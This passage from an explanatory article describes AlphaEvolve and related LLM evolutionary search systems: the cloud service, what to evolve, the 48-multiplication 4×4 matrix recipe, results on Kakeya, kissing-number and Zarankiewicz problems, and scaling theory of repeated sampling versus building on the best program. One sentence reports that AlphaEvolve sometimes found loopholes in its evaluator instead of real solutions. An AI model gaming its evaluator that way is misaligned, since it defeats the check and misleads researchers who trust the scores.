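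Early customers of the commercial version also used far fewer programs than FunSearch. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report about 200 iterations at the retailer Coolblue and nearly 6,000 programs at the payments company Klarna. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with about 100 programs and using thousands for hard problems. The service allows at most 100,000 programs per experiment, too few for a search on FunSearch's scale.

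Making fewer model calls doesn't necessarily reduce the total computing, because each program can take a long time to evaluate. Running 5,000 programs that are search heuristics for 1,000 seconds each takes about 58 days of machine time, although the work can be split across many machines.

The table describes typical use and is not a controlled comparison. AlphaEvolve had newer models, richer prompts and often different problems, so the table cannot show how much of the saving came from each change. Novikov and colleagues also removed individual parts of AlphaEvolve and found that each of those parts helped.

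### What should evolve?

AlphaEvolve can search the same problem in very different ways, depending on what the user asks it to evolve. Novikov and colleagues describe four options, shown here for fitting 26 circles into a square.

| What evolves | What a mutation changes | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | The positions and sizes of the circles | Short objects that a small edit can usefully improve |
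| A program that constructs the object | A rule that places circles in rings, for instance | Symmetric objects with a short description |
| A search heuristic | A method of moving circles around to find a better layout | Irregular objects |
| A search heuristic and the object together | A method of improving the best layout found so far | Hard problems that need several stages |

FunSearch took the second approach with cap sets. Novikov and colleagues offer their advice about symmetric and irregular objects only as a hypothesis. They do not say when evolving the object itself works best, but it is a natural choice when the object is already a program, such as a kernel (a small, heavily used routine that runs on an AI chip).

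Many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results came from the fourth approach. Each new heuristic received the best construction found so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early heuristics were good at making large gains from a random start, while later ones made small adjustments to constructions that were already good. The last heuristic may therefore be useless from a random start and unable to reproduce the result by itself.

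Georgiev and colleagues also used what they call generalizer mode, in which a program must solve a problem for any size n. The evaluator tests the program on a range of sizes. The researchers hoped the model would find a pattern in its solutions for small n and turn it into a general formula. This is harder than finding one good object, but the resulting program can give mathematicians a result to try to prove.

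Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises against using AlphaEvolve for problems such as linear programming, where existing algorithms give exact solutions and will probably do better.

Posing a problem well can take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a first version may take hours to write but many attempts to get right. Those months of revision are part of the human contribution, which a count of model calls does not include.

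### What is public?

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025, with a white paper and a notebook containing its mathematical constructions and code to check them, but did not release the source code. Six days later, *OpenEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source version. InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve Enters Google Cloud as an Agentic System for Algorithm Optimization* (2025) reports that Google Cloud opened a private preview in December 2025. Google Cloud made the service generally available on July 9, 2026.

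On Google Cloud, Google runs the language models, the program database and the software that builds prompts. The user's computer collects new programs, tests them and sends back the scores. A company can therefore keep the evaluator and its data on its own machines, but it has to send Google the program to be improved. This arrangement only partly suits companies with code they cannot share, although InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) presents it as useful for them.

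InfoQ points out that Google's announcement included no prices and that all its performance figures came from Google or its customers. As a rough guide, OpenEvolve's developers estimate that model calls in their system cost $0.01 to $0.05 per iteration with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.08 to $0.30 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older models. At those rates, 1,000 iterations would cost $10 to $50 with Flash or $80 to $300 with Pro, plus the cost of running the evaluator.

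Open versions can produce competitive results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another open system and reports that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The system also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less informative because it used published scores and the two systems did not have equal budgets.

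The AlphaEvolve white paper does not give the number of islands, the features that define the grid, the odds of choosing each parent or the original split between Flash and Pro. Its charts comparing versions of the system show the search budget only as a percentage, so readers cannot tell how many model calls each version used. Google Cloud's documentation describes the current service in more detail, but the only setting it lists for the evolutionary algorithm is how often to choose parents from the Pareto frontier. Customers can inspect every program from their own searches but cannot change the grid or the islands to test how much each contributes.

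## What has the loop discovered in mathematics and algorithms?

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications instead of 49. A computer can multiply large matrices by applying the method to blocks within blocks, and the saving grows at every level.

### Multiplication as a three-dimensional array

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, combines each row of A with each column of B. The top right entry of the answer C, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method needs eight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum, and instead found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic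 (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out the seven products like this:

| Product | Added to | Subtracted from |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₁₂, c₂₂ | |
| p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | c₁₂ | c₁₁ |
| p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₂₁ | c₂₂ |
| p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ | |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁, c₂₂ | |
| p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₁₁, c₂₁ | |
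| p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | c₂₂ | |

Adding p₁ and p₂, for instance, gives the right value for c₁₂ because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel.

To search for such recipes, researchers represent matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array. The entries of A run along one side, those of B along the second and those of C along the third. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is a term in the sum for its C entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the array has 64 cells, eight of which hold a 1.

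The aim is to write this array as a sum of simple terms, called rank-one tensors. Each term is built from three lists of weights, one for the entries of A, one for B and one for C, and each of its cells is the product of three weights, one from each list. The product p₁ corresponds to a term with weight 1 for a₁₁, 1 for b₁₂, −1 for b₂₂, 1 for both c₁₂ and c₂₂, and 0 for everything else. Each term requires one multiplication, so a recipe with seven multiplications splits the array into seven terms. The smallest number of terms that works is the array's rank.

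For 4 × 4 matrices the array has 4,096 cells, and finding its rank is extremely hard. Novikov and colleagues noted in 2025 that the rank was unknown even for 3 × 3 matrices.

### Why one multiplication matters

Strassen's algorithm never swaps the order of A and B in a product, so it still works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so the algorithm multiplies seven pairs of blocks using seven multiplications each, for a total of 49. Algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, but they do not split the matrix this way and cannot be applied to blocks.

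If n = 4^k, a recipe for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices can be applied at k nested levels to multiply n × n matrices. With 49 multiplications per level, the total is 49^k = n^(log₄ 49), or about n^2.807. With 48, it is 48^k = n^(log₄ 48), or about n^2.793. The recipes also need additions, but these affect only the constant in front of the power of n.

Two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns require six levels:

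| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 68.7 billion |
| 49 per level | 13.8 billion |
| 48 per level | 12.2 billion |

The new recipe saves about 12% of the multiplications at this size, and more for larger matrices.

### The program that found the recipe

AlphaEvolve evolved a search heuristic to look for the 48 terms, rather than having the language model write them down. The starting program used gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. It filled the lists of weights with random numbers, added up the terms and measured how far the sum was from the target array. It then repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce this error.

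The evaluator ran each evolved program on several matrix sizes from different random starting points. The score combined the smallest number of terms the program reached with the share of starting points that led to that number, so a program could improve its score without setting a record. The evaluator also rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number, because the resulting algorithm had to be exact.

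The final program resulted from 15 mutations. Novikov and colleagues print the changes, which include:

- smaller starting weights and a different optimizer
- random noise in the weights, the gradients and the target array
- occasional replacement of weights with random values
- a penalty, phased in during the run, that pulls weights toward whole or half numbers
- a limit on large weights that tightens and loosens in cycles

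The noise can help the search escape a dead end, and the penalty makes it less likely that rounding will ruin a nearly correct solution. Most of these techniques are familiar in machine learning, but the loop found a combination that worked on a problem where specialized solvers had failed.

The evolved programs improved on the best known algorithms for 14 matrix sizes. The number of multiplications needed fell from 66 to 63 for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, and from 93 to 90 for 4 × 5 times 5 × 6. For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the records of 23 and 93. The 4 × 4 result came from a simple starting program, but for some other sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

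### How much the 48 is worth

The original algorithm uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers normally takes three or four ordinary multiplications. For a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, 48 complex multiplications can therefore require more ordinary multiplications than the schoolbook method's 64. The extra work is a constant factor, so it does not change the exponent.

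Dumas and colleagues soon removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's recipe. Inserting an invertible matrix V and its inverse between A and B does not change the product AB, since the two cancel. Changes of this kind turn one recipe into another with the same number of multiplications, and the researchers found one that makes every weight a fraction. The new version works in any number system that allows division by 2. It does not work in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, but a recipe with 47 multiplications had existed for that case since 2022. The team's later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), deals with rounding errors.

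Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve was first, but Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result with complex numbers in November 2024. Kaporin's algorithm is different, and later work indicates that no change of this kind can remove its complex numbers.

The practical benefit is small so far. Dumas and colleagues' direct version takes about 10.8 × n^2.793 operations, counting additions as well as multiplications. By the same formula, Strassen's seven products, with 18 additions and subtractions, take about 7 × n^2.807. The new method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have trillions of rows, far more than any computer can store. A reworked version lowers the 10.8 to 7 but adds some extra work, which matters less as n grows.

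The record of 48 has held up better than its practical value. Other mathematicians have found infinitely many essentially different 48-term recipes. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, examined one of them and proved that any shorter recipe must differ from it in at least 13 terms, so small changes cannot turn it into a 47-term recipe. The proof does not rule out a 47-term recipe that differs by 13 terms or more.

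AlphaEvolve improved one small recipe, but the resulting exponent of 2.793 was not a record, because other methods had already reached about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that lowers the exponent to 9/4, and in November added an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, which settles how fast matrix multiplication can be for very large matrices. Outside researchers have since re-proved the October result. OpenAI could not have reached 9/4 by applying a 4 × 4 recipe level by level, because a recipe with 23 multiplications would give an exponent of about 2.262, and one with 22 would give about 2.230, which the November proof rules out.

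### More than 50 other problems

The AlphaEvolve white paper also covers more than 50 problems in mathematics where the goal is to find the best possible construction by some measure. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the matched constructions probably cannot be improved. Most of the new results were on problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to formulate them.

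Many of the gains were tiny. For a problem set by Paul Erdős about how little two functions can overlap, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, less than one part in 100,000. Systems that also update the model's weights during the search have since lowered the bound further. In geometry, AlphaEvolve fitted a set of hexagons into a larger hexagon with sides of 3.942 instead of 4, a reduction of about 1.5%.

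AlphaEvolve improved the record on a problem about sums of random numbers. Two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2 and added. The problem is to choose the distribution that makes the peak of the sum's probability density as low as possible. One natural choice gives π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once thought was the best possible. By 2025 they had lowered this to 1.5099, using distributions made of many flat steps. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5053, then 1.5032 after the researchers told it about a method from the earlier work. Georgiev and colleagues report that Damek Davis then tried many other optimization methods without improving on this. The true minimum is at least 1.28, which leaves a large gap below the best value found.

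A related problem asks how close the density of the sum can come to being completely flat, on a scale where 1 would be perfect. Here the record changed hands:

| Who | Score |
|---|---|
| Best before AlphaEvolve | 0.8892 |
| AlphaEvolve, quick experiment | 0.8962 |
| Boyer and Li, gradient-based methods | 0.9016 |
| AlphaEvolve, longer run | 0.961 |

The AlphaEvolve team returned to the problem after seeing Boyer and Li's result. Within a few hours, AlphaEvolve also began using gradient-based methods, then added its own heuristics and produced a function with 50,000 steps. This closed about two thirds of the original distance to 1, but the function is so irregular that it is difficult to plot, and it does little to explain why it works.

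### The study of 67 problems

Gómez-Serrano and Tao then worked with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner on the larger study mentioned earlier, which includes both solved and unsolved problems. They report on every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly, so the study gives a fairer picture than a list of successes. AlphaEvolve matched or nearly matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

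Hints from researchers greatly helped AlphaEvolve, for example on the problem of difference bases. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6. The goal is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n. This set gives 16/6, or about 2.667, and the previous record, a set of 128 numbers for n = 6,166, was only slightly better at 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat that record alone. It reached 2.6390 after the researchers chose a classical construction called Singer difference sets and gave it the code. The improvement is about 8% of the distance from the old record to the proven lower bound of 2.434.

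AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when it was told only that a better result was possible. A Nikodym set contains, for every point in the space, all the other points of some line through that point. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest Nikodym set it could in a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. It left out only about q log q points. The researchers ran the experiment again and told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points existed, which is far more when q is large, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the known bound in several ways.

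Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem than when the user was not. The expert's advice shapes everything the model writes afterwards, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. The researchers attribute the best results to the combination of the two.

AlphaEvolve improved on a published solution to a problem about overlapping triangles, but its general method relied on an existing idea. The task is to place n thin triangles, each leaning at a different angle, so that they cover as little area as possible. For particular values of n, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by Keich within 5 to 10 steps of evolution, or one to two hours. Its arrangements looked irregular and did not suggest a general rule. When the researchers asked for a readable program that works for every n, its first attempts did worse than Keich's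 construction for large n. It did well only after the prompt suggested Keich's method as a starting point. The resulting programs usefully extend that method to values of n that are not powers of 2.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It also struggled when the score gave little sign of progress. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the search went better when the score measured the distances between cylinders than when it counted how many touched. In some experiments, AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions.

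### From a construction to a proof

AlphaEvolve, like FunSearch with cap sets, usually improves only one of the two bounds on a quantity, because a construction can prove that a value is achievable but not that it is the best possible. A construction that works in every case tested still needs a proof that it always works.

The study's most complete example concerns Kakeya sets. These contain a line in every direction, and the aim is to make them as small as possible. The researchers worked in a space whose coordinates are the remainders after division by a prime p, so in three dimensions it has p³ points. They used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. AlphaEvolve found a rule for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, worked out a formula for the size of the sets and proved it:

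p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 13, this gives 697 of the 2,197 points. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check line by line.

The first two terms of the formula match the best earlier result, so only the small remaining terms improve. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was almost the same as a published one, which the researchers had not given it, though the language model may have seen it in training. Deep Think's proof for this case involved elliptic curves, a subject in number theory, and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

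For three-dimensional Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising but complicated construction that Deep Think struggled to analyze. Mathematicians simplified this construction and added a probabilistic argument. They obtained a better bound than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best, though the final answer does not use AlphaEvolve's own construction. Tao wrote a separate paper on the result.

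The study also includes problems with known answers. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists an optimal tile arrangement for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem among AlphaEvolve's improvements. This result is better described as a rediscovery, because the problem's setters already knew the solution.

Failed searches can also be useful. In a May 2026 update on AlphaEvolve by Novikov and colleagues, Tao says that mathematicians can now quickly test a conjectured inequality for counterexamples. If the search finds none, the conjecture becomes more plausible, and the best examples may suggest how to prove it.

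### Kissing spheres

The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 in two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

AlphaEvolve searched for 593 directions in which to place the spheres, penalizing each overlapping pair. Rounding errors kept the total penalty from reaching exactly zero, but once it was below about 10^−20, a mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement must exist nearby.

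The record of 593 still stood when Georgiev and colleagues published their table of kissing numbers in November 2025. The best upper bound was 868, so raising the lower bound from 592 to 593 closed 1/276 of the gap. The result is correct, and the problem goes back to Isaac Newton, but the new bound gives almost no indication of whether the true answer is closer to 593 or 868.

### Zarankiewicz and Ramsey numbers

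A construction sometimes settles a question because other mathematicians have already proved the matching limit. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve on such a problem in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. The problem is to find the largest number of ones that can be placed in a grid of zeros and ones with m rows and n columns, if no three rows and three columns may have ones in all nine cells where they cross.

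For three grid sizes, OpenEvolve found a grid that reached the known upper bound, which settled the exact answer:

| Grid | Most ones possible |
|---|---|
| 11 × 21 | 116 |
| 11 × 22 | 121 |
| 12 × 22 | 132 |

In each case the search supplied one half of the proof, and earlier mathematicians had supplied the other.

Bhan and colleagues also give lower bounds for 41 other grid sizes. As far as they know, nobody had published explicit values for these before, so there was no earlier record to beat. They tested the method on seven grids with known answers and it found the right number for only four, so some of the 41 bounds are probably below the true values too.

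Some evolved programs were more informative than others. Of the seven that reached the exact answer, two did little more than print a finished grid. Two used a repeating pattern that shifts from row to row. The other three started from a given grid, removed some 1s at random and put back as many as the rule allowed. Bhan and colleagues think the last method may also work for other grid sizes.

Each program produced two grids. The first had to obey the rule and scored higher the more ones it contained. The second could break the rule and scored higher the fewer violations it had relative to its number of ones. Scoring the second grid rewarded programs for getting close to a denser solution that the search had not yet found. Each case cost about $15 to $30, so this kind of search does not need a large laboratory's budget.

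The two-part score came from work at Google on Ramsey numbers. Any group of six people contains three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. A group of five may contain neither, so the Ramsey number for three and three is 6. For larger groups of acquaintances and strangers, most exact values are unknown. A network of people that avoids both patterns gives a lower bound, and a computer can check that it does avoid them. Bhan and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds for seven Ramsey numbers in 2026. As with the kissing number, a better network narrows the range without settling the value, and a better upper bound would need a different kind of argument.

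### Constructions that prove limits on algorithms

Complexity theory studies which problems computers can solve quickly. For some problems, researchers suspect that no fast algorithm can find the best answer, so they ask how close a fast algorithm can get. The Traveling Salesman Problem, for instance, is to find the shortest route that visits every city. A hardness result for this problem is a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee a route within a certain percentage of the shortest, assuming a standard conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

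The system only finds constructions, but these can help prove that a problem is hard. Proofs of hardness often use gadgets, small structures that translate one problem into another. A computer can check whether a gadget has the required properties, and an existing theorem then turns a better gadget into a stronger limit on every possible fast algorithm. Georgiev and colleagues note that Nagda and colleagues used constructions found with AlphaEvolve to obtain new hardness results for a version of the Traveling Salesman Problem and for MAX-k-CUT. In MAX-k-CUT, the task is to divide a network into k groups so that as many links as possible run between groups.

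## Why can the search keep improving when the model does not change?

The search can keep improving because the prompts change even though the model does not. Given the same prompt, a frozen model always has the same range of possible proposals. As the search finds better programs, it adds them to the database and uses them in later prompts, so the model's edits start from better code.

### A fixed rule with changing input

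A fixed rule can give better and better answers if each answer becomes the next input. An ancient method for finding the square root of 2 takes a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is off by about two millionths. Applying the rule to 1 every time would always give 1.5.

In program search, the model's output is random and often worse than its input, so the loop also needs a way to choose which versions to keep. Li (2026) tested the effect of this choice in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, where Claude Haiku 5.5 repeatedly edited a program that plans a route through 60 cities. The starting program always went to the nearest unvisited city, and its score was defined as 1. When Li kept every edit that ran, the average score fell to 0.852. When a new version replaced the old one only if it did better on 64 sample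 maps, the average rose to 1.068.

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) gives a formal version of the loop, slightly simplified here. Let H_{t−1} be the record of all attempts before round t, with their scores. A selection rule σ picks some of them, and the prompt contains the task and the selected attempts:

R_t = σ(H_{t−1}, t), c_t = Prompt(task, R_t).

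Repeated sampling, or asking the model many times from the same prompt and keeping the best answer, is the special case in which R_t is always empty. Everything the search has learned is in the database H. Deleting it would mean starting the search again with a model no better at the problem than before.

The evaluator gives the search new information. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) asked a model to write instructions for sorting customer-support tickets into six queues. The original instructions left out the queue names, so the model had no information about which names the evaluator would mark correct. Without feedback, its instructions sorted none of the test tickets correctly. The evaluator then returned four wrong answers at a time, with corrections. When every proposal started from the original instructions and the same four mistakes, accuracy reached 50%. When each proposal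 started from the best instructions so far, accuracy reached 92.5%, because solved cases no longer appeared in the feedback and other mistakes took their place.

Corrections like these are much more informative than a score. A score shows only which of two programs did better, not why.

### How far repeated sampling gets

How quickly the best score rises under repeated sampling depends on the tail of the distribution, that is, on how fast high scores become rare. In an exponential tail, every extra point makes a score rarer by the same factor. If all the scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ, the expected best of N samples is

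(1/λ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ (ln N + 0.577)/λ.

To see where the sum comes from, suppose N light bulbs are switched on together and their lifetimes are exponentially distributed with rate λ, so an old bulb is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The first failure comes after 1/(Nλ) on average, the next takes another 1/((N−1)λ), and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for another 1/λ. The last bulb's lifetime is the highest of the N values, so its average is the sum of these times.

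Each doubling of N therefore adds about 0.69/λ, however large N already is. With an average score of one point, the expected results are:

| Samples | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 |

The first thousand samples gain 6.5 points over a single sample, and the next 999,000 gain only 6.9 more.

If the tail of the score distribution is not exponential, the best score grows at a different rate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses a theorem from extreme value theory: after suitable rescaling, the best of many samples follows one of only three types of distribution, regardless of the shape of most of the original distribution. If scores have a hard ceiling, the best of N samples gradually approaches it. If scores follow a bell curve, the best grows roughly like the square root of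 2 ln N, which is even slower than log N. The best of a thousand samples is then about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above. If very high scores are more common than in an exponential tail, the best can grow like a power of N, which is much faster.

Experiments have to determine which of these applies. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used a reward model to score a small language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They found that the upper tails of the score distributions closely matched those of a bell curve. The scores an evaluator gives to programs may be distributed differently, especially when one new idea can raise the score a lot.

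### Fifteen improvements, one at a time

Suppose a program needs 15 improvements, the number of mutations behind AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result. Suppose also that they must come in a fixed order and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any model call. A search that keeps each improvement needs an average of 100 calls to find the next one, or about 1,500 calls in total.

If the 15 improvements are independent, the chance that a single answer contains all of them is (1/100)^15, or 1 in 10^30. At a million answers per second, finding such an answer would take more than two million times the age of the universe.

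Repeated sampling can also stop at a partial success, so it is fairer to compare how many calls each method needs for a given number of improvements:

| Improvements | Repeated sampling | Building on the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 15 | 10^30 | 1,500 |

Suppose each call to the frozen model has a 1 in 100 chance of making any given improvement, independently of the others. With N calls, repeated sampling from the same starting point finds a program with about log₁₀₀ N improvements, because a single call has to make all of them and their probabilities multiply. Building on the best program so far finds about N/100, because the search keeps each improvement and each takes about 100 calls.

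Building on a good start helps even when it is done only once. Li and colleagues generate several openings to an answer, try a few completions of each, and then use the remaining samples to complete the most promising opening. In their simple model, scores follow a bell curve. If the openings and the completions contribute equally to the variation in scores, N samples used this way do at least as well as N^1.125 ordinary ones once N is large. By that formula, a million samples would do at least as well as 5.6 million ordinary ones. The advantage disappears if all openings are equally good, because there is nothing to select, or if every completion of an opening gets the same score, because there is nothing left to improve. It is also tiny compared with the advantage in the 15-step example, which selects 15 times instead of once.

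### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that every improvement raises the score. If two of the 15 changes help only when they appear together, the search has to find both in one call. That takes 10,000 calls on average and raises the total from 1,500 to 11,300. If three must appear together, the total rises to about a million. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) explains the same pattern in the theory of evolutionary algorithms, where a typical algorithm takes about n² tries to make n improvements that each have a chance of about 1/n, but about n^k tries when k changes must be made at once. For n = 100 and k = 5, that is 10,000 tries compared with 10 billion.

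A database that keeps more than the top scorers can reduce this problem. It may keep a program with only one of the two changes until the search finds the other, just as the database in the packing example kept the "most room" rule before it was useful.

A fixed order is a fairly pessimistic assumption. If the 15 improvements could come in any order, any of them would do at the start, so the first would take only about 7 calls, and all 15 would take 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15), or about 332 calls. However, the improvements must also be reachable from the programs the search already has. An early improvement can commit a program to a design that rules out later ones, and the search may then never find all 15, however many calls it makes.

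The figure of 10^30 also assumes that the model cannot make several improvements in one step. Language models often can. In Lehman and colleagues' test, for example, the model fixed five bugs at once. If the 15 improvements came in five groups of three, and each group had a 1 in 100 chance, repeated sampling would need 10^10 calls instead of 10^30, and building on the best program would need 500. If the model could make all 15 improvements in one step, there would be no reason to build on earlier programs.

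The child must also keep what was good about its parent. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, imagine a program made of k blocks, each either right or wrong. A model that rewrites the whole program has a 50% chance of getting each block right, so it needs about 2^k rewrites to get them all right. Keeping the best version so far does not help, because every rewrite changes every block. If the model rewrites one block at a time, it needs about two tries per block. For 20 blocks, that is about 40 calls instead of a million. Meyerson and Qiu assume that ordinary software can find the boundaries between blocks and that the score counts the correct ones, which is seldom true of real code.

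Li points out that if edits ignore the current program, keeping the best one is the same as repeated sampling. In Li's bin-packing experiments, building on the current program beat repeated sampling when the prompt asked for an improved or alternative version, but lost to it when the prompt asked for a rewrite. Search-and-replace edits like AlphaEvolve's always keep part of the current program, since they leave every line they don't quote unchanged.

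### Why progress slows down

Real improvements do not all have the same chance of appearing. Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms handle this by sorting all possible solutions into levels by score. Let m be the top level, and let p_i be a lower limit on the chance that one round takes the search from level i to any higher level. Then

expected number of rounds ≤ 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_{m−1}.

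This is the fitness-level bound. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) notes that if an improvement has a chance of at least p per round, the average wait for it is at most 1/p. The search never returns to a level it has left, so the waits can be added together. Their sum is an upper limit because, as *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) explains, visiting every level is the worst case, and a search may skip some. For 15 improvements, each with a 1 in 100 chance per round, the bound is 1,500 rounds, as before.

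The rarest improvements contribute the largest terms to the sum. OneMax, a standard test problem, shows what this does to progress. The solution is a string of n zeros and ones, the score is the number of ones, and each round flips every digit with a chance of 1/n. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) gives the chance of improving a string that already has i ones as at least

(1 − 1/n)^{n−1} × (n − i)/n.

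The chance shrinks as i grows because fewer zeros are left to fix. For a string of 100 zeros, the bound comes to about 1,400 rounds:

| Part of the search | Rounds allowed by the bound |
|---|---|
| First 50 ones | about 190 |
| Next 40 | about 420 |
| Last 10 | about 800 |

The very last digit accounts for about 270 of these rounds, more than the first 50 together.

Program search may slow down even more. Suppose each call has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the first improvement, and each later improvement is half as likely as the one before. Fifteen improvements then take 100 + 200 + 400 + … = 3,276,700 calls, and the last takes half of them. The number of improvements again grows only like the logarithm of the number of calls. Building on the best program is still far better than repeated sampling, because each new improvement doubles the number of calls instead of multiplying it by 100,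 but progress is no longer steady.

The FunSearch run that Davis described slowed from one new vector for every 1.2 model calls to one for every 21,900. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on eight tasks and also found that most improvements came early. Each run had only 300 proposals, so the slowdown can begin long before a search reaches FunSearch's scale.

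The fitness-level bound also requires that the search never lose its best program. A noisy evaluator can break this condition, because a mediocre program with a lucky test result may outscore a better one. Li simulated a search that stores each program's score from a single test, with noise as large as the natural variation in program quality. The recorded best score was 2.0 standard deviations above the program's true quality after 32 evaluations and 3.6 above it after 8,192, so part of the apparent progress was luck. An exact evaluator, such as one that counts the vectors in a cap set, avoids this problem.

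### Staged search heuristics

Changing the method as the problem changes is one way to slow the decline in the p_i. AlphaEvolve's staged search heuristics, described earlier, do this because each one starts from the best construction so far.

The same heuristic can therefore score well at one stage and badly at the next. Large changes work well at first because almost any sensible rearrangement helps, but they usually ruin a construction that is already good.

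Here is an invented example for the problem of 26 circles in a square, scored by the sum of their radii:

| Heuristic | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|
| Try many random layouts | none | 2.400 |
| Move and swap single circles | 2.400 | 2.610 |
| Shift all the circles by tiny amounts | 2.610 | 2.635 |

Starting with tiny shifts would probably have left the search with a slightly improved version of a poor layout, and it would almost certainly have found nothing better than 2.610 if it had tried random layouts again at the end. No single heuristic has to work well at every stage, so the model can write a short program for the current one. In the bound, p_i is now the chance that the model writes a heuristic that improves the current construction, which may be much higher than the chance that it writes one that reaches the same result from a random start.

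AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum on the circle problem from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gain of less than 0.1%. A method built for fine adjustments is well suited to gains this small.

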